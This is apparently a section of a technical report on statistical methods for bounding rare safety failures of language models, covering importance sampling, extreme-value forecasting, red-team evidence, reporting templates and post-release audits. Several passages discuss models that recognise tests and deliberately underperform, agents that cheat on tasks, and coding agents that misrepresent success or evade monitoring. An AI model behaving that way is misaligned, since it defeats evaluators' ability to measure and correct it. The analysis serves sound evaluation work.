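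A filter's threshold also has to hold under the shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) examines language models that make decisions and may abstain. Certifying one threshold on ordinary data and another on deliberately shifted data, then using the stricter, led to the fewest violations of the error limit. The paper found this only after the fact and says it needs to be confirmed on further shifts.

### When the same input becomes more likely to fail

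Every method so far, except for the λ term, requires f(x) to stay the same. If it changes to f′(x), the failure rate in use changes by

Σ P(x) · [f′(x) − f(x)]

and the tester has to add an upper limit on this to any of the bounds above. Ben-David and colleagues include a similar term in their simplest bound and expect it to be small in practice. A log of inputs contains no information about it, since the inputs may look exactly as they did before.

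Priye and colleagues compared the two kinds of change in a system that sorts users' requests by intent. The system could abstain, but at least 90% of the answers it gave had to be correct. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of traffic, only 75% of its answers were correct. Reweighting with the exact shares raised this to 93.5%, though the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When they instead changed the correct outcomes on the same inputs, reweighting could not help because the mix of inputs was unchanged. Recalibrating on fresh labels restored the required accuracy after a mild change, but roughly halved the share of requests the system answered. After a change twice as severe, recalibration made the system abstain on every request.

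Companies cause such changes themselves when they alter the settings around a model. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) calibrated sets of answers that should contain the correct one 90% of the time, then used them under different settings. It changed either the numerical precision of the stored weights or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. On one dataset, the sets contained the correct answer 90.2% of the time with matching settings but only 63.9% on average with mismatched ones. On another, the figure fell only from 90.1% to 86.3%, so a company can't use the same allowance for every such change.

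A new prompt template can have the same effect. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set an abstention threshold to keep the error rate below 10%. At the same threshold, the error rate was 20.3% with a template that asked the model to reason step by step and 7.8% with one in formal academic language. After such a change, the tester has to judge new outputs produced under the settings users will get.

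### Models that recognise tests

The covariate shift assumption also fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, because the same request then has a different chance of failure in testing than in use. If the signs of a test are counted as part of the input, the tests never include the inputs that users send, so the importance weights are infinite. Reweighting the test results cannot repair the bound in either case.

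Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests, never fails on those, and behaves on the others as it does in use. If recognition doesn't depend on how difficult the request is, the failure rate in testing is (1 − r) · F, where F is the failure rate in use. A 1% bound from 299 tests without a failure then becomes 1%/(1 − r) in use. This is 2% if r is one half and 10% if r is 90%, and there is no bound if the model recognises every test. r can't be determined from the test results, because a safe model and a model that recognises every test would both pass them all.

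Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. Evaluators commonly check a test procedure by running it on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and measuring how often the procedure brings it out. Kaur points out that this overstates the procedure's power if the tested model recognises tests and the reference model does not. Adding tests of the same kind may not help either. If the model settles on one way of behaving whenever it infers that it is under test, all the results reflect that single choice, so a thousand clean tests may be little better evidence than one.

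## Failures too rare to find by sampling

To show that a model fails on fewer than one request in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 random tests without a failure. The number grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the failure rate to rule out. Some of the harms that companies most want to exclude may be even rarer. Choosing tests instead of sampling them at random can reduce the number of tests needed, but only when failures follow a pattern that the tester can exploit.

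### Lower bounds for random and adaptive tests

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves how far off an estimate must be when failures depend on a rare trigger. The proof compares two models that behave identically except on a set of trigger inputs. One model fails on every trigger input and nowhere else, and the other never fails. Triggers make up a share ε of the test distribution and a share s of inputs in deployment.

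If the tester draws n inputs at random from the test distribution, they all miss the triggers with probability (1 − ε)^n. The results are then the same for both models, so the tester has to give both the same estimate. Their true failure rates are 0 and s, so that estimate is wrong by at least s/2 on average over the two. Srivastava's proof loses a factor of two along the way, and shows that for at least one of the models

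expected error ≥ (s/4) · (1 − ε)^n

In the earlier spreadsheet example, triggers made up one test in 100,000 but half of all use. With 299 tests, the formula gives an expected error of at least 12.5 percentage points.

This bound applies only to testers who draw inputs at random. A tester who chooses inputs could find the spreadsheet failure in one test by attaching a spreadsheet. To cover adaptive testers, Srivastava hides the triggers at random. Every possible input is a trigger with probability ε, independently of the others. Each new query therefore has a chance ε of hitting a trigger, however the tester chose it, and n queries hit one with probability at most nε. If ε is one in 100,000, a thousand queries have at most a 1% chance of hitting a trigger. A random polynomial with n coefficients can generate triggers that are independent across any n inputs, so the set doesn't have to be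 a giant list.

The adaptive bound that follows is much weaker than the one for random tests:

expected error ≥ (ε/4) · (1 − nε)

The theorem's bound contains ε instead of s because a randomly scattered set has about the same share of every distribution, including the one in use. If ε is one in 100,000, the guaranteed error is at most 0.00025 percentage points. A tester who ran no tests and reported a failure rate of zero would be off by about 0.001 points. The theorem therefore shows that, in the worst case, no strategy can reliably tell a failure rate of ε from zero with far fewer than 1/ε queries. It does not show that adaptive testers can badly misjudge failures that are common in use.

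Both bounds describe worst cases, and the second requires failures with no pattern, but real failures usually have one. Random tests of the support assistant take 357 requests on average to produce a failure, while obfuscated requests take ten. In another example, the tester used ten tests to find the turn in a conversation at which the assistant began to break its rules, out of 1,024 possibilities. In both cases, the tester already had a belief or a surrogate that represented the pattern. If failures are scattered at random, or depend on a feature that the surrogate doesn't represent, the surrogate ranks tests no better than chance. Selection can therefore find failures in fewer than roughly 1/ε tests only when the surrogate captures their pattern. Srivastava leaves open how much adaptive testers can gain on less adversarial kinds of model.

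### What an unsuccessful search proves

A search that finds no failures is evidence of safety only if the same search would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model. Kaur expresses this with two rates: q₁, the chance that a campaign produces a harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. An unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). In bits, the evidence is

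κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

These bits measure how far one particular result shifts the odds. Unlike expected information gain, they can exceed the tester's initial entropy.

| Success rate against an unsafe model, q₁ | Success rate against an acceptable model, q₀ | Evidence from one unsuccessful campaign | Probability that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
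| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 6.49 bits | 1.1% |

The first three rows use Kaur's illustrative rates, not measurements of real red teams. A campaign might succeed against 85% of acceptable models if the scoring rule counts mildly objectionable replies, which a skilled operator can get from almost any model. Five such campaigns without a success provide 2.92 bits, less than the 3.17 bits from a single campaign of the first kind. An attack success rate measures only q₁, so it can't distinguish between the two kinds of campaign. A tester using a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to get 3.17 bits if an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on one in 2,000.

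As before, a whole adaptive campaign counts as one trial, so a tester who counted its 100 probes separately would claim 317 bits instead of 3.17.

Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, an unsafe reference model like those described in the previous section. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed against them. The measurement also needs enough campaigns. If nine of ten campaigns against the control succeed, the estimate of q₁ is 0.9, but the 95% lower bound is only 0.61. With q₀ at 0.1, using that lower bound reduces the evidence from one unsuccessful campaign to 1.2 bits. If the control is easier to break than the tested model, the estimate of q₁ will also be too high. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. A tester who can only put an upper limit on q₀ should use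 that limit, so that any error understates the evidence.

### The harm-rate boundary

For a fixed benchmark, the same reasoning gives the lowest failure rate at which a clean run means anything. Suppose an unsafe model fails on a share p of prompts and an acceptable model on a smaller share rp. After n independent tests with no failures, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of

τ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n ≈ exp(−n · p · (1 − r))

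If the tester can afford at most N tests, no clean run can reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their starting value unless p is above

p_min ≈ ln(1/τ) / (N · (1 − r))

The table gives Kaur's values for r = ½, meaning that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Chance that it passes all 520 AdvBench prompts | Clean tests to halve the odds | Clean tests to cut the odds tenfold | Clean tests to cut the odds a hundredfold |
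|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Running 100,000 tests without a failure can halve the odds that a model is unsafe only if an unsafe model would fail on at least about 1 in 72,000 prompts. To reduce the odds a hundredfold, the failure rate must be at least about 1 in 11,000. The required reduction depends on how bad a mistake would be. A company that starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the hundredfold reduction.

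With 520 prompts, a clean run is stronger evidence than a run with one failure when the unsafe model's failure rate is above about 0.13%. At a rate of 1%, a clean run provides 3.78 bits in favour of the acceptable model. A run with one failure still provides 2.77 bits in favour of the acceptable model, because the unsafe model would be expected to produce about five failures. At a rate of 0.001%, a clean run provides only 0.004 bits in favour of the acceptable model, while a run with one failure provides almost a full bit in favour of the unsafe model.

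The boundary depends on how the tester defines the problem. A stricter scoring rule that also flags borderline replies raises p, which can move a category of harm above the boundary. If an acceptable model never fails, the required number of tests is roughly half the figure in the table. For harms that remain below the boundary, Kaur recommends that companies stop enlarging their benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur leaves open whether adaptive methods can improve on the 1/p scaling, but the hidden-trigger argument implies that they can do so only for failures with a pattern.

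### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure rate of one in a million can arise in two ways. One request in a million might always cause a failure, or every request might cause one with probability one in a million. The overall failure rate, Σ P(x) · f(x), is the same in both cases. In the first case, the tester has to find the right input but only needs to run it once. In the second, the tester can use any input but has to run it a very large number of times.

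Rare outputs are easier to study than rare inputs because the model computes the probability of each output. A tester with access to the model's parameters can therefore calculate exact importance weights for outputs, but usually does not know the distribution of inputs in deployment.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that a single run can miss many failures. They gave five safety-trained models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Some of these replies may be false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests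 even if the model never failed.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

To estimate f(x) for one prompt without so many samples, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model and draw replies from that. They build it by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely. If p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of reply y under the original and the unsafe version, the estimate from N replies is

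f̂ = (1/N) Σ [p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] · hᵢ

where hᵢ is 1 if the judge finds reply i harmful. The estimate is unbiased as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

Suppose the original gives a harmful reply in 1 of every 10,000 samples, and the unsafe version gives one in half of its samples. With 500 samples, the original has a 5% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. The unsafe version produces about 250, and if their weights are similar, the estimate is accurate to within about 5%.

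Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but it may also produce replies that the original model would almost never give, so the weights become very uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the unsafe version close to the original. They mix the two models' probabilities for each word, then switch to the original model alone after a set number of words. They use a tenth of the prompts to choose how much to steer and mix, and when to switch.

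The method estimated probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Its estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is weakest for the rarest events, because the reference estimates came from only 10,000 plain samples. At a rate of one in 10,000, that many samples would contain one failure on average, and a single observed failure is compatible with any rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also left out prompts for which plain sampling found no failures. Some of the method's estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low to check by sampling.

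A low estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

Fewer samples are enough for an estimate, but not for a guaranteed bound. Drawing half of the replies from the original model caps the weights at 2, which again doubles the number of clean tests that the betting method needs, to about 59,900 for a rate of one in 10,000. The estimate needs only 500 samples because it relies on the unsafe version covering the main ways the original fails. If the original can also fail in a way that steering doesn't make more likely, 500 samples will probably contain no example of it. Mixing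 the two models' probabilities equally at each word gives a much looser cap than mixing whole replies, because the weight can double with every word and reach about a million after 20 words.

### Training a better unsafe version

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the unsafe version by changing the model's weights. Steering and its tuning need examples of the failure, which are hard to get when it occurs once in a billion samples. This method instead uses a surrogate score that rises as a reply gets closer to the failure. It repeatedly samples from the current unsafe version and adjusts the weights to raise the score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

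Their analysis splits the estimate's error into two parts. Let μ be the true probability of the failure, N the number of samples and h the share of samples in which the unsafe version fails. Then

variance / μ² = (1/N) · [(1 − h)/h + χ²/h]

The first part is large when failures are still rare. The second part contains χ², which measures how unevenly the unsafe version has raised the probabilities of different failing replies. χ² is zero if every failing reply has become more likely by the same factor.

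Suppose a model is equally likely to leak a password in plain text or in code. The unsafe version leaks it in half of all samples, but 99.9% of those leaks are in plain text. χ² is then about 249. With 128 samples per run, 94% of runs contain no coded leak and give estimates of about half the true probability. A run with one coded leak gives an estimate about eight times the true probability. If the unsafe version had made both kinds of leak more likely by the same factor, the typical error would be 9%. A tester who sees only plain-text leaks has no sign of the problem, because those leaks all have similar weights.

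Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events defined by the presence of particular tokens (words or parts of words) and with probabilities below one in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. Single estimates could still be far off. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate after training, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. The largest model tested had about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such rare events on larger models would take too much sampling.

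The surrogate score does not have to identify the failure exactly. To estimate how often an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, a tester could use a score that rises when the agent issues a delete command. Many high-scoring runs would be harmless, which wastes samples but does not bias the estimate. A score that misses one method of deleting the data is more dangerous, because training may then make that method even less likely to appear, and the penalty can't bring it back.

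### Weighted ensembles

It is also possible to sample only from the original model and spend more effort on replies that start badly. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do this in four steps:

1. Start N replies, each with weight 1/N, and let the model write a few words of each.
2. Sort the partial replies into bins by how likely they seem to end in a failure.
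3. Copy or drop replies at random so that each bin has about the same number, and divide the bin's total weight equally among them.
4. Continue writing, repeat steps 2 and 3 at set points, and add up the weights of the finished replies that fail.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial replies look dangerous and together have 1% of the total weight. After step 3, 500 dangerous-looking replies share this 1%, and 500 others share the remaining 99%. The tester can then explore 50 times as many continuations of dangerous-looking replies. The estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester forms the bins, because copying and dropping replies do not change a bin's weight or, on average, what it contains.

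Good bins are hard to find, though. Liu and colleagues used a small story-writing model and a prompt for which the chance of a toxic story was about one in 80,000. Their best method, which sorted early fragments by the model's internal activations and later ones by a toxicity score, was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Sorting by toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, and sorting at random was 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best bins and 14,336 samples per run, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability itself.

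Liu and colleagues also ran the steering method of Angell and colleagues on this prompt. Judging by the spread of results over 40 runs, it was about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling, whereas Angell and colleagues had found it more efficient. One prompt on a tiny model isn't enough to tell which result is typical, but it does show that steering can make an estimate worse.

Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when a company changes its definition of a failure. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. The best weighted ensembles gave estimates within about 2% of the new reference probability, while estimates from steering and another method that samples from an altered distribution were about 60% too low. The latter two methods had concentrated on replies that met the old definition and rarely produced the newly included ones.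 As with any new scoring rule, the tester must choose the definition without looking at the samples.

### Splitting a rare event over inputs

The methods so far hold the prompt fixed. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study rare inputs instead. They use models that always choose the most likely next token, and estimate how often a random input leads to one particular token. The probabilities range from one in a billion to one in 100,000.

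Their method is a form of multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a million might consist of six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. A thousand samples can estimate each step's probability to within about 10% of its value, and multiplying the six estimates gives the overall probability.

Changing one word of a text can alter a model's prediction abruptly, so Parulekar and Liu work with the model's final internal activations, which can change gradually. They score an activation by how close the target token is to being the model's first choice. In each round, they discard the lowest-scoring activations, copy the rest, and move the copies slightly without letting their scores fall below that round's cutoff. They repeat this until the target token is the model's first choice.

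The moves have to stay within the range of activations that real inputs produce, which the method approximates with a fitted distribution. That distribution treats the activation's components as independent after rescaling, which they are not. The mismatch caused some severe underestimates, especially on hexadecimal text. Earlier methods that searched directly over inputs often found no input that led to the target token and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition, another earlier method, recombined parts of different activations as if they were independent and usually overestimated, most of all for the rarest events.

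The best method depends on how heavily overestimates and underestimates are penalized. When the two counted about equally, splitting did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, quadratic logit decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. A safety tester might prefer that tendency, but it does not guarantee an upper bound. These models are also tiny, and a single token is a much simpler event than a harmful reply.

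### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A company may care more about the most dangerous prompt its model will receive after release than about any one test prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that prompt's f(x) from far fewer queries than the model will receive after release. The method uses extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size.

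Their method computes f(x) for every test query and fits a straight line to the ten highest values, relating −log(−log f(x)) to the logarithm of the number of queries. Under this fit, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies log f(x) for the worst query by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has an f(x) of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A model that looks safe in a test of 1,000 queries could therefore fail one time in ten on the worst of 100,000 queries in use.

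The main experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

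To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. Its forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates as inputs to such forecasts, which would remove the need for a fixed sentence and most of the sampling.

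The company can also forecast the chance of at least one failure in n queries, 1 − Π(1 − f(xᵢ)). This can be high even if no query is very dangerous. With 100,000 queries that each fail one time in 100,000, the chance is 63%.

These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, that users do not adapt their attacks to the model, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a trigger that always makes the model fail. A set of 900 queries will contain no trigger 98% of the time, and the ten highest values will then show no sign of it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from a thousand queries to a billion would go far beyond their evidence.

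### Choosing which prompts to sample again

Testers who have already run each prompt a few times can use the results to decide which prompts to test further. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* sampled five replies to each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five times. A classifier trained on the five-reply results, using text embeddings and simple features of the wording, ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. The study then checked the ranking against a separate run of 150 replies per prompt.

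| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in five replies | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts with a failure in 150 replies | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Failure found among the top-ranked tenth | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Improvement over random choice | 2.54 times | 1.87 times |
| Share of all hidden failures found | 25.4% | 18.7% |

For Qwen, following up the top tenth takes about 74,000 replies instead of 738,000. Much simpler rules did nearly as well. Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed gave improvements of 2.40 and 1.68 times. Similar prompts evidently tend to fail together, and a search can use this to beat random testing.

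The extra sampling hardly changed Qwen's overall failure rate, which was 7.50% with five replies per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but it doubled the number of prompts known to fail, from 771 to 1,554. Five replies per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate over the benchmark, but not to list the prompts on which the model needs repair. Some of the listed failures may be judging errors, since the automated judge agreed with a human reviewer on only 80% of 200 replies.

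A low rank is not evidence that a prompt is safe. About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures ranked outside the top tenth. Sampling 150 replies to a prompt has only a 1.5% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies. A tester looking for failures that rare could instead use the ranking to choose prompts for importance sampling.

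## Reporting the result and checking it after release

Readers cannot tell from a bound alone how the tester chose the inputs, when the tester stopped, or which requests the bound covers, so a company needs to publish enough about its tests for an outsider to recompute the result. The company also needs to keep checking after release, because the mix of requests and the model's behaviour can both change.

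### A report for the support assistant

Suppose the company tests the support assistant with the even mixture of random and searched requests and bets against a failure rate of 1%. The table shows one possible outcome.

| Field | Entry | What to conclude if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1% of requests get a reply that breaks the written scoring rule; set before testing | The company may have chosen the claim to fit the results |
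| Target distribution | All requests logged in the month before testing: 90% ordinary, 9% long, 1% obfuscated | The result covers the test inputs and says nothing about use |
| Trial unit | One request with one reply | The number of independent tests may be far below the number reported |
| Selection rule | Half drawn at random from the log, half by the search; probability of every draw logged | The failures are examples, and their share does not estimate the failure rate in use |
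| Weight cap | 2 | A few unlikely draws could decide the result |
| Stopping rule | Bet fixed at λ = −0.4; stop when the wealth reaches 20 or after 2,000 tests | The tester may have stopped at a lucky moment, so the 95% is too high |
| Tests and failures | 1,034 tests; 48 failures (47 obfuscated, 1 long, 0 ordinary) | Nobody can check the bound |
| Bound | 1% at 95% confidence | A reader can compute it from the other fields |
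| Linking assumption | The mix of requests and the chance of failure on each stay the same after release | The bound describes last month's requests only |
| Model version | Weights, system prompt, settings, retrieval and filters, each with a version number | The product in use may not be the one tested |

A reader can redo the calculation from these entries. Each of the 986 passes multiplies the wealth by 1.004, each failure on an obfuscated request by 0.995, and the failure in a long conversation by 0.49. The final wealth is 20. The weighted estimate of the failure rate is 0.22%. Without the selection probabilities, a reader could calculate only the raw share of failures, 4.6%.

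### Kaur's template and adaptive tests

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a company would fill in for each model and category of harm before citing a clean run as evidence of safety. For adaptive tests, the trial unit matters most, and it is the prompt if the tester logged the selection probabilities and the whole campaign otherwise. A report that uses the whole campaign as the unit also has to include the campaign's success rates against an unsafe model and an acceptable one.

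The template has no fields for selection probabilities, a weight cap or a stopping rule, so a company that searches for failures has to add them. It also calls for the exact binomial bound calculated from the raw counts. For 48 failures in 1,034 tests, that bound is about 6%, and it applies to the test distribution rather than to deployed use.

Another useful field is the gap between the model's failure rates on known attacks and on attack families held out of the search. A surrogate trained on known attacks steers the search towards similar ones, so finding few failures may only mean that the search didn't try unfamiliar attacks.

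The fields for statistical power matter when a company claims that a new model is safer than the old one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. A benchmark can therefore be large enough to bound one model's failure rate at 1% but much too small to compare two models.

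The company already has the data for most of these entries. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact number of failures and tests, and none with the information on clustering needed to interpret it. Kaur also wants companies to publicly register their categories, sampling strategy and decision rule before they decide on release. Without this record, a reader has to trust that the company set the claim and the stopping rule in advance.

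### Four prompts out of 328

The 2023 Claude 2 model card is a good test of the checklist. Four of its 328 prompts led to a bad response in five tries. The trial unit is the prompt, and both counts are exact. If the prompts are independent, a reader can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 2.8% of prompts drawn in the same way would produce such a response in five tries.

The share of bad responses is harder to determine because four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 bad responses out of 1,640 (0.24% to 1.2%). If Anthropic counted a prompt as bad when at least one of its five responses was bad, the share of bad responses cannot on average exceed the share of bad prompts, so the 2.8% bound also covers responses. A bound calculated from the number of bad responses, which is missing, would probably be tighter.

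The result supports a claim about one old model, Claude 2, on one kind of prompt. A reader would also need to know how common such prompts were in use to estimate how often users met harmful responses.

### A public tracker of cheating agents

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%.

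The tracker's overview page gives these rates without the number of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Astra's score is a multiple of 0.8% but Sol's is not, so some scenarios must have several variants.

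Faisal also gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. With that much uncertainty, chance could easily explain the difference between 0.8% and 1.1%, but not the difference between 0.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%.

More repeats would make the scores more precise for these 25 scenarios, but would do little to show how the agents behave in others. A claim about other scenarios has to count each scenario as one trial. Even if the 25 were a random sample of the tasks an agent might meet, and it cheated in none of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of tasks in which it would cheat would be 11%. If scenarios in the same environment always gave the same result, there would be only 11 independent trials and the bound would be 24%.

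Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios themselves rather than randomly sampling them from real work. The test can therefore rank models whose results differ widely on this fixed set of tasks, but it can't show that Astra cheats on 0.8% of the tasks that users give it. Gray Swan does keep the test items private, which makes it harder for developers to patch the exact cases.

The choice of unit matters even more in Gray Swan's public attack competitions. In the November 2026 round, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 157,308 of the messages (2.8%) broke a model's safeguards. Of those people, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once. They averaged 133 successes each, so many of the breaks probably repeat a trick that had already worked. The 2.8% measures how often an attacker's message succeeds, while the 26% is more useful to a company that wants to know how many determined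 attackers will get through. That figure pools all the models, though, so it isn't the success rate against any one of them.

### An outside judgement of a safety argument

Many claims about AI risk do not rest on a failure rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. The argument has eight main claims, stated in words, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Readers can't recompute such a conclusion, so the judgement of an informed outsider carries more weight.

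In October, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Nobody had shown that the search for misalignment would succeed against an unsafe model, so its failure to find any was weak evidence of safety.

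An outside review also needs a checklist that covers what the reviewers saw and who controlled publication. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. METR also judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

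Kaur suggests making such arguments easier to check by calculating a limit on how far each piece of evidence could shift belief. An argument would then be unsound if its stated confidence exceeded what all its evidence together could support. Kaur has worked out that limit only for clean benchmark runs, and doubts whether the idea would work in real safety arguments, which mix numbers with qualitative reasoning.

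### Random audits of live traffic

After release, the company can draw interactions at random from each day's traffic and have reviewers judge them by the scoring rule from the release tests. If it audits 100 a day and finds 8 failures in a month's 3,000 audits, the exact binomial bound on that month's failure rate is 0.48% with 95% confidence. This bound is tighter than the release bound and needs no importance weights. Auditing also avoids much of the problem of models that recognise tests, because the requests come from real users.

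User complaints are a poor substitute because someone who tricks the assistant into breaking its rules has got what they wanted and is unlikely to report it.

Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. If the sessions were a simple random sample, the sampling error would be only about 0.3 percentage points. But they came from a public dataset and Transluce's own traffic, so how typical these users are matters more than the sampling error.

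### A sequential alarm

Audits also let the company detect a rise in the failure rate. Applying an ordinary significance test to the results every day would eventually produce a false alarm, for the same reason that extending a test run until it passes eventually produces a false pass. Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed a sequential method in 2021 that allows continuous checking. It raises an alarm only when a lower confidence bound on the current failure rate exceeds the upper bound from before release plus a tolerance, so harmless changes in traffic do not set it off.

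If the company has a fixed limit of 1%, it can use the betting game with the direction of the bet reversed. The tester now bets that failures are more common than 1%, so λ is positive. With λ = 1, each audited interaction multiplies the wealth by

1 + (Y − 0.01)

which is 1.99 for a failure and 0.99 for a pass. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening while the failure rate stays at or below 1%.

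At the 2.15% failure rate of the earlier drift example, the average growth in log wealth per audit is

0.0215 · ln 1.99 + 0.9785 · ln 0.99 = 0.00496

and the number of audits needed is about ln 20 / 0.00496 = 604, or six days at 100 a day. The average is nearer 650, because the last failure usually carries the wealth past 20, and roughly one alarm in ten would take more than 1,300 audits.

The best constant bet for this drift, λ = 1.16, would need 596 audits, so guessing the new rate slightly wrong adds few audits. But if the rate rises only to 1.5%, λ = 1 needs about 7,100 audits, while the best bet, λ = 0.51, needs about 2,700. If the new rate is below 1.44%, a tester who bets λ = 1 loses wealth on average and may never get an alarm. Splitting the initial wealth between a large and a small bet covers both large and small rises.

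The figure of 604 audits also depends on the game starting when the drift does. If the game instead starts at release and the assistant runs at its original 0.28% for 30 days, the 3,000 audits in that period would reduce the wealth to almost nothing. After the drift, the alarm would then take about 5,500 more audits, or 55 days. Starting a new game each month with a full stake would fix this but raise the chance of a false alarm within a year to as much as 46%.

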